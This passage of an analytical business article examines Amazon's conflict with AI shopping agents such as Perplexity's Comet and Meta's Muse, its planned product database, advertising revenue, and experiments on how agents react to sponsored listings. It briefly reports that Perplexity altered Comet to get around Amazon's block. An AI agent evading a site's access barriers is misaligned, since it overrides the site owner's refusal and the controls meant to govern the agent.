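| Buy for Me | Other shops' pages and checkouts | Through the email address on the order | Yes | Amazon removes products on request |
| Comet | Customers' Amazon accounts | No | Yes | Perplexity got around Amazon's barrier |
| Muse | Customers' Amazon accounts | No, according to Amazon | Yes | Meta declined to remove Amazon |

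Amazon can object to Comet and still crawl Walmart's public pages without contradicting itself, because reading a public page is very different from acting inside an account. Anyone can see the price of painkillers on Walmart's website, but an Amazon account contains addresses, past orders and a way to pay. If an agent misreads a page, it can spend a customer's money, whereas a crawler would record a wrong fact. US hacking law also treats public pages more leniently, as the *hiQ* ruling showed.

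But Amazon's objections go beyond agents in accounts. Its robots.txt rules bar AI crawlers from its public product pages, and its terms forbid visitors to collect descriptions and prices. The World Product Graph would need the same kinds of pages and facts from other shops. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair for public data, unless Amazon respects other shops' refusals as it expects them to respect its own.

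On its page for website owners, Amazon already names three of its bots, Amazonbot, Amzn-SearchBot and Amzn-User, and says sites can control them through robots.txt. Identifying bots this way is much better than posing as Chrome. If the World Product Graph used a named crawler that obeyed every refusal, Amazon could defend the simple rule that each site decides who may read it.

Amazon's approach is less even-handed in the details. If a shop's robots.txt allows other search bots and doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot, Amazon's crawler will visit too. A shop that only wanted to appear in Google's results may therefore admit Amazon without thinking about it. Amazon may also use what Amazonbot collects to train its own AI models, although Kaziukėnas thinks its own blocks are meant to stop others from training on its data.

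A site's owner could also reasonably prefer an agent that buys from the site to a crawler that collects its data. Purchases need more care, because a mistaken order causes returns and complaints, but they bring in money. When Comet buys Cartridge 40XL on Amazon, Amazon gets the order. If Amazon's crawler copies a list of compatible printers from Shop C, Shop C gets nothing, and it may lose a customer who finds the answer on Amazon and buys the ink there.

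### Why Buy for Me is the hardest case

Amazon's statement about Muse applies to apps that "offer to make purchases on behalf of customers from other businesses", which is exactly what Buy for Me does. The button places orders and takes payment details from customers, so Amazon can't defend it as merely reading public pages.

Amazon can argue that it operates openly, because its orders come from a "buyforme.amazon" email address and so merchants get more disclosure than Amazon got from Comet. But merchants such as Angie Chua, the stationery seller, didn't learn that they were taking part until the orders came in. They complain that Amazon never told them, just as Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit its store.

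Amazon's better defence is that it stops when asked. It removed Chua's products after she objected, though she says some listings remained. By contrast, Amazon says Perplexity released a new version of Comet to get around a barrier. Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse.

Amazon's rule for itself is therefore to start without asking and stop on request. By that rule, Amazon can fairly blame Meta for refusing to withdraw Muse when Amazon objected, but not for sending it without asking first.

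Buy for Me also seems to stay out of customers' accounts at other shops. The special email address suggests that Amazon orders as a new customer, so its software wouldn't see what the shopper had bought there before. But using that address may also keep the merchant from getting the shopper's own email address. When Comet buys something on Amazon, Amazon keeps the customer's address, purchase history and the ability to contact the customer. If losing customer relationships is a serious harm, Buy for Me may harm small merchants more in this way than Comet harms Amazon.

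The right to refuse is also less useful to a small shop. Amazon has engineers who can detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, and lawyers who can take legal action against its maker. Chua had to spot the orders herself and write to Amazon.

Amazon's turn to contract law could eventually help such shops. If Amazon persuades a court that terms of service can bind the company behind an agent, other retailers could add similar terms and cite the ruling against Amazon. This would help little against a crawler, which may read public pages without accepting any terms. It would help more against Buy for Me, because a shop can require anyone placing an order to accept its terms at checkout, including Amazon through its software.

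## Would the database make AI agents come to Amazon?

According to 东方财富网, the people who described the plan to Reuters said that once Amazon had the world's largest product database, agents would have to look for goods on Amazon instead of on other retailers' sites. This would also help protect Amazon's fast-growing advertising business.

Amazon currently blocks several of the best-known agents, so bringing agents to its site would take a change of policy as well as a database. Amazon's data would have to be better than what agents can get elsewhere, and Amazon would have to admit them on terms their makers accept. Agents' visits would also have to earn Amazon money even though no person sees the adverts.

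An agent could also look on Amazon but buy elsewhere. It could learn from Amazon that Cartridge 40XL fits both printers, then order it from Shop C. Amazon would earn nothing, even though it supplied the hardest part of the answer.

### How many people shop through agents?

On October 29, 2026, Andy Jassy told analysts on Amazon's third-quarter earnings call that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet. Constantin quotes him as calling the experience "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". Jassy expects Amazon to work with "horizontal agents", meaning general assistants that work across many shops. But he thinks Alexa for Shopping will be the main agent people use to shop on Amazon, because it already has their past orders, address and payment details.

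Jassy also said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't, but this doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more. Shoppers are more likely to ask for advice about a television than about toothpaste, so orders made with the assistant's help would be larger even if it had no effect on spending.

Reuters' sources describe Amazon's executives as more worried than Jassy sounded, and the early figures for Meta's Muse help explain why. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within about seven weeks of its release. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said that shopping was its most common use, that more than a quarter of users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was above $200.

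These figures allow a rough estimate of Muse's size as a shopping channel. If those 2.5 million people (a quarter of 10 million) each made one $200 purchase a month, Muse would handle $1.5 billion of shopping in three months. That is about 1.3% of the $112.9 billion in North American sales that Amazon (2026) reported for the third quarter. The true share is probably lower, because some people who "shop" with Muse may only ask for suggestions, and Amazon's sales figure counts only its fees, not the full price, when an outside seller makes the sale.

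If Muse had 100 million users with the same habits, it would handle $15 billion a quarter, equivalent to about 13% of Amazon's North American sales. The $200 average order also matters, unless a few very expensive orders explain it, because people tend to research a $200 purchase first, and research is the part of shopping where Amazon is weakest.

The investment bank JPMorgan expects Muse to keep growing and said in September that it could become the most widely used consumer AI app after ChatGPT, according to 金融界's *小摩：Muse有望成为ChatGPT后最广泛使用AI应用，重申Meta“增持”评级* (2026). The forecast is about general use of the app, with little about shopping. JPMorgan also said Meta's generous free allowance made Muse easy to try, so some early users may leave if Meta starts charging them. The bank did not expect Muse's income to become clear until 2027.

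Evidence from Walmart supports Jassy's view that buying through AI is still awkward. Walmart let shoppers buy some of its products inside ChatGPT. Walmart executive Daniel Danker told Wired in March 2026 that the conversion rate there, meaning the share of visits that end in a purchase, was about a third of the rate for shoppers who clicked through to Walmart's own site.

The test covered one checkout design, in which a person chats with an assistant and then pays in the same window. An agent such as Muse, which can carry out the whole task, could do better or worse. Walmart doesn't seem discouraged, since it is among the companies that have agreed to work with Muse.

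### What an agent costs Amazon in adverts

Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $78.0 billion over the latest twelve months, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026). The quarterly figure was 9.7% of Amazon's net sales.

Advertising matters more to Amazon's profit than that percentage suggests. Amazon's North American and international segments, which include its shops, together made an operating profit of $10.3 billion in the quarter. Amazon doesn't publish its profit from advertising, but if it kept half of each advertising dollar, that profit would have been about $9.8 billion, nearly as much as the two segments' combined profit.

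Not all of this money is at risk from shopping agents. The total includes adverts on other companies' sites and apps and on Prime Video, which people may still watch even if an agent does their shopping. Amazon doesn't publish a figure for its own store alone.

Growth in advertising revenue fell from 26% in the second quarter, excluding currency effects, to 12% in the third. Amazon attributes most of the slowdown to moving Prime Day, its big annual sale, from July to June in most large countries. Adding the two quarters together removes most of this effect, but growth still slowed. Advertisers spent $39.45 billion in those six months, 18% more than a year earlier, whereas growth had been 22% in each of the previous four quarters.

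Jassy said outside agents did not cause it, and the timing supports his claim. Amazon began blocking Muse less than three weeks after Muse launched, so the agent had little time to affect a three-month total. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the last quarter of the year.

The loss from an agent's order depends on what the shopper would have done without the agent. Suppose Amazon earns $5 when a person buys ink on its site: $3 in seller fees and $2 from adverts they see while shopping. When an agent places the same order, Amazon earns only the $3. If Amazon blocks the agent, some of the agent's users will buy on Amazon themselves, earning it $5 each, and the others will buy elsewhere, earning it nothing.

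On 100 such orders, Amazon earns $300 if it lets the agent in. If it blocks the agent, it earns $5 from each shopper who comes directly, so it needs 60 of them to earn the same $300. In this example, Amazon should admit the agent only if blocking it would lose more than 40% of the orders. If the agent's maker paid Amazon $1 per order, admitting the agent would earn $400, and Amazon should admit it if blocking would lose more than 20% of the orders.

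The World Product Graph could strengthen the case for keeping agents out, a possibility that Reuters' sources don't seem to have mentioned. If better data gave people more reason to visit Amazon themselves, Amazon would lose fewer orders by blocking agents.

### Do agents respond to adverts?

Amazon might recover some advertising income if sponsored listings influenced agents as they influence people. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated shops.

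*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, describes a mock online marketplace where AI models that can read pictures of web pages chose products. The researchers randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so they could measure the effect of a "sponsored" label separately from the product's quality.

The models were less likely to choose a product with a sponsored label and more likely to choose one that the marketplace endorsed. They all favored the top row of the page, but different models preferred different columns. They generally reacted to prices and ratings in the same direction as people do, though some models reacted far more strongly than others.

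An advertiser on Amazon usually pays for a better position and gets the label with it, so the two effects work against each other. In an invented example, eight equally good cartridges each have a 12.5% chance of selection. Suppose a better position makes one of them 1.5 times as attractive to the agent, and the sponsored label reduces its appeal by a fifth. Its weight is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, against 1 for each of the others, and its chance is 1.2/8.2, or about 14.6%. The advert still helps a little, but the same position without the label would give 1.5/8.5, or 17.6%. With a slightly weaker position effect or a larger label penalty, the paid position would reduce sales.

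Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested several models on hotel bookings in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* and got a more mixed result. The agents neither ignored adverts nor consistently avoided them. They responded mainly to keywords and structured data, such as prices and availability. An advert that states the price and free dates might therefore be useful to such an agent, while a picture of a happy family on a beach would have little effect on it.

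A marketplace's own endorsements may influence AI agents more than adverts do. If agents trust a label such as "top pick", Amazon could influence their choices by deciding which products get it. Amazon could not easily sell that influence, because an endorsement that brands can buy is an unlabelled advert. Makers of agents could also set them to ignore such labels once they noticed the effect.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. An agent with this habit would use whichever source it consulted first, even if another database were more complete, and the company that built the agent largely decides which source that is.

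All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The agents of late 2026 are considerably more capable and may compare more offers before choosing. But the results differed between the models tested, so neither Amazon nor its advertisers can assume that what works on one company's agent will work on another's.

### Where else can an agent get product data?

Whether agents would have to look on Amazon depends on how much of Amazon's data they could get nowhere else. The size of the database is a poor measure of this. Suppose an agent can answer 85 of 100 product questions from other sources and 95 from Amazon's database. It can answer at least 80 of them from either, so Amazon is the only source for 10 to 15, even though its database covers 95.

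Much of what the World Product Graph would add is available elsewhere. Agents can read other shops' public pages, brands can reuse their product feeds if their contracts allow it, and Google already has the Shopping Graph. Amazon's records of returns and deliveries are more exclusive, but they cover only goods sold through its own store, so a database of products sold by other shops would add little to them.

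Retailers can also connect to agents directly. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, is a set of rules for doing so. If Shop C used it to sell through ChatGPT, a purchase could work like this:

1. Shop C sends OpenAI a product feed.
2. A shopper asks ChatGPT for ink that fits both printers, and ChatGPT finds Cartridge 40XL in the feed.
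3. ChatGPT sends the proposed order to Shop C, whose software replies with the delivery options, the tax and the total.
4. The shopper approves the order. The payment service gives Shop C a token, a kind of single-purpose payment permit limited to that shop and a maximum amount.
5. Shop C charges the token, ships the ink and handles any return.

Amazon plays no part in this purchase. The second step is the weak point, because the feed may not include a list of the printers the cartridge fits. A good database of relations between products would help here, but OpenAI could also get that list from the printer's maker. The in-chat checkout is less essential than the feed, which is just as useful to an assistant that sends shoppers to the merchant's site to pay. In March 2026, after disappointing results such as Walmart's, OpenAI began letting merchants handle more of the checkout themselves.

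Herrera reports that Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed Meta's Muse. An agent that Amazon blocks can therefore still find most everyday goods. Zuckerberg said Meta would work with reluctant companies on terms that make sense for them.

Some retailers may withhold their product feeds from AI agents. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, the Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali warns that a retailer selling through ChatGPT could end up paying a "toll" on a sale it would otherwise have made on its own site. If many retailers withheld their feeds for this reason, agents would have worse data, and Amazon's data would be more valuable to them. But little-known shops would have less reason to withhold their feeds from agents, just as they have less reason to withhold them from Amazon.

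If agents came to depend on Amazon's database, Amazon could decide how its rivals' goods appeared to them. A retail chain that dislikes paying OpenAI a fee would probably dislike depending on Amazon even more, and it could avoid that by supplying its product data directly to several agents.

### Amazon's deals with AI companies

Amazon has kept open the option of admitting outside agents. In Lessin's *My Interview With Andy Jassy*, Jassy said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Amazon was looking for ways to work with other companies' shopping chatbots on its site. AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a newsletter for merchants, also reports that Amazon is in talks with AI companies. By the October earnings call, Amazon had not announced an agreement that would let a major outside agent shop in its store.

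Amazon has signed large deals with the same companies for other purposes. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which was to develop customized models for Amazon's consumer products. Amazon's third-quarter results list new cloud agreements with OpenAI and with Meta, whose shopping agent it had blocked a month earlier. Amazon also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud business and owns a stake in Anthropic.

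These deals give Amazon a partial hedge. If people do more of their shopping through AI, the companies that run the agents will need more computing power, which Amazon sells. The cloud unit earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter. But a cloud contract brings no shoppers to the store, and Amazon would have to sell a lot of extra computing to replace the revenue from adverts that people see while shopping there.

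The deals could still help Amazon in a negotiation about shopping. As an investor and supplier, it has regular contact with OpenAI and something to offer besides product data. But OpenAI also has bargaining power, because it can send its users to Walmart. According to AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, Amazon buys adverts in ChatGPT but doesn't list its products there. The newsletter argues that Amazon may end up paying to win back its own customers, at prices set in another company's auction.

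Amazon could also lose advertising revenue to the companies that make the agents. If brands come to believe that ChatGPT or Muse determines which ink people buy, they may move part of their budgets from Amazon to OpenAI or Meta. Meta already earns most of its income from adverts. A database that agents consult in the background would not stop this, because brands would still pay the company whose agent talks to the shopper.

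Amazon's dealings with merchants show how it might share data with AI agents without opening its store to them. In September 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced a test version of a plugin that lets merchants use their Amazon data inside Anthropic's Claude. A plugin for shoppers could work similarly. An agent would send Amazon a question, and Amazon would return a few products with prices and delivery dates. Amazon would know which agent was asking, could limit what the agent copied, and could include sponsored products in the reply.

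Amazon also sells its shopping-assistant technology to other retailers, according to Retail Systems' *Amazon offers AI shopping tools to rival retailers*, so it can earn money from shopping on other sites even if agents never visit its own. Those retailers might not let Amazon add their product data to the World Product Graph, and a cautious retailer would forbid it in the contract.

Competitors' prices limit the fee Amazon can charge. Suppose Amazon can deliver Cartridge 40XL for $22 and Shop C charges $24. If the agent's maker passes Amazon's fee on to the shopper, a fee above $2 makes Shop C cheaper. Faster delivery or easier returns might justify a slightly higher fee. Bishop (2026) writes in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* that it is still an open question how money will change hands and whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents.

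### When would the claim hold?

The outcome depends mostly on whether the data is exclusive and on how Amazon treats agents.

| Can agents get the data elsewhere? | Amazon's policy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blocks agents | Agents shop at other stores |
| Yes | Admits them | Agents treat Amazon as one shop among several and buy there when its price or delivery is best |
| No | Blocks agents | Some shoppers come to Amazon themselves, and others accept a worse answer elsewhere |
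| No | Admits them free of charge | Agents use Amazon's answers but may buy from another shop |
| No | Admits them for a fee, or shows sponsored products that influence them | Agents come to Amazon, and Amazon earns money from their visits |

Only the last row matches what Reuters' sources described. Amazon is currently closest to the first row, since it blocks leading agents and they can find much of the same information elsewhere. Building the World Product Graph would not by itself change either fact.

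The database would most plausibly draw AI agents to Amazon for purchases where a mistake is expensive and public information is poor, such as spare parts for old appliances. If Amazon alone could reliably say which pump fits a ten-year-old dishwasher, an agent's maker might well pay a small fee for the answer, because a wrong part would annoy its customer. An agent buying a particular shampoo needs only a price and a delivery date, which dozens of shops can supply.

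Amazon could also benefit from the database without attracting any agents. If better data makes Alexa for Shopping noticeably more accurate, fewer people will send Muse or ChatGPT to shop for them, and those who stay on Amazon will keep seeing its adverts. This fits Jassy's prediction that Amazon's own assistant will be the main one in its store, and Amazon wouldn't need an agreement with Meta or OpenAI. But people would have to prefer a shop's own assistant to one that can compare every shop, and Bishop notes that it isn't yet clear whether shoppers want agents at all.
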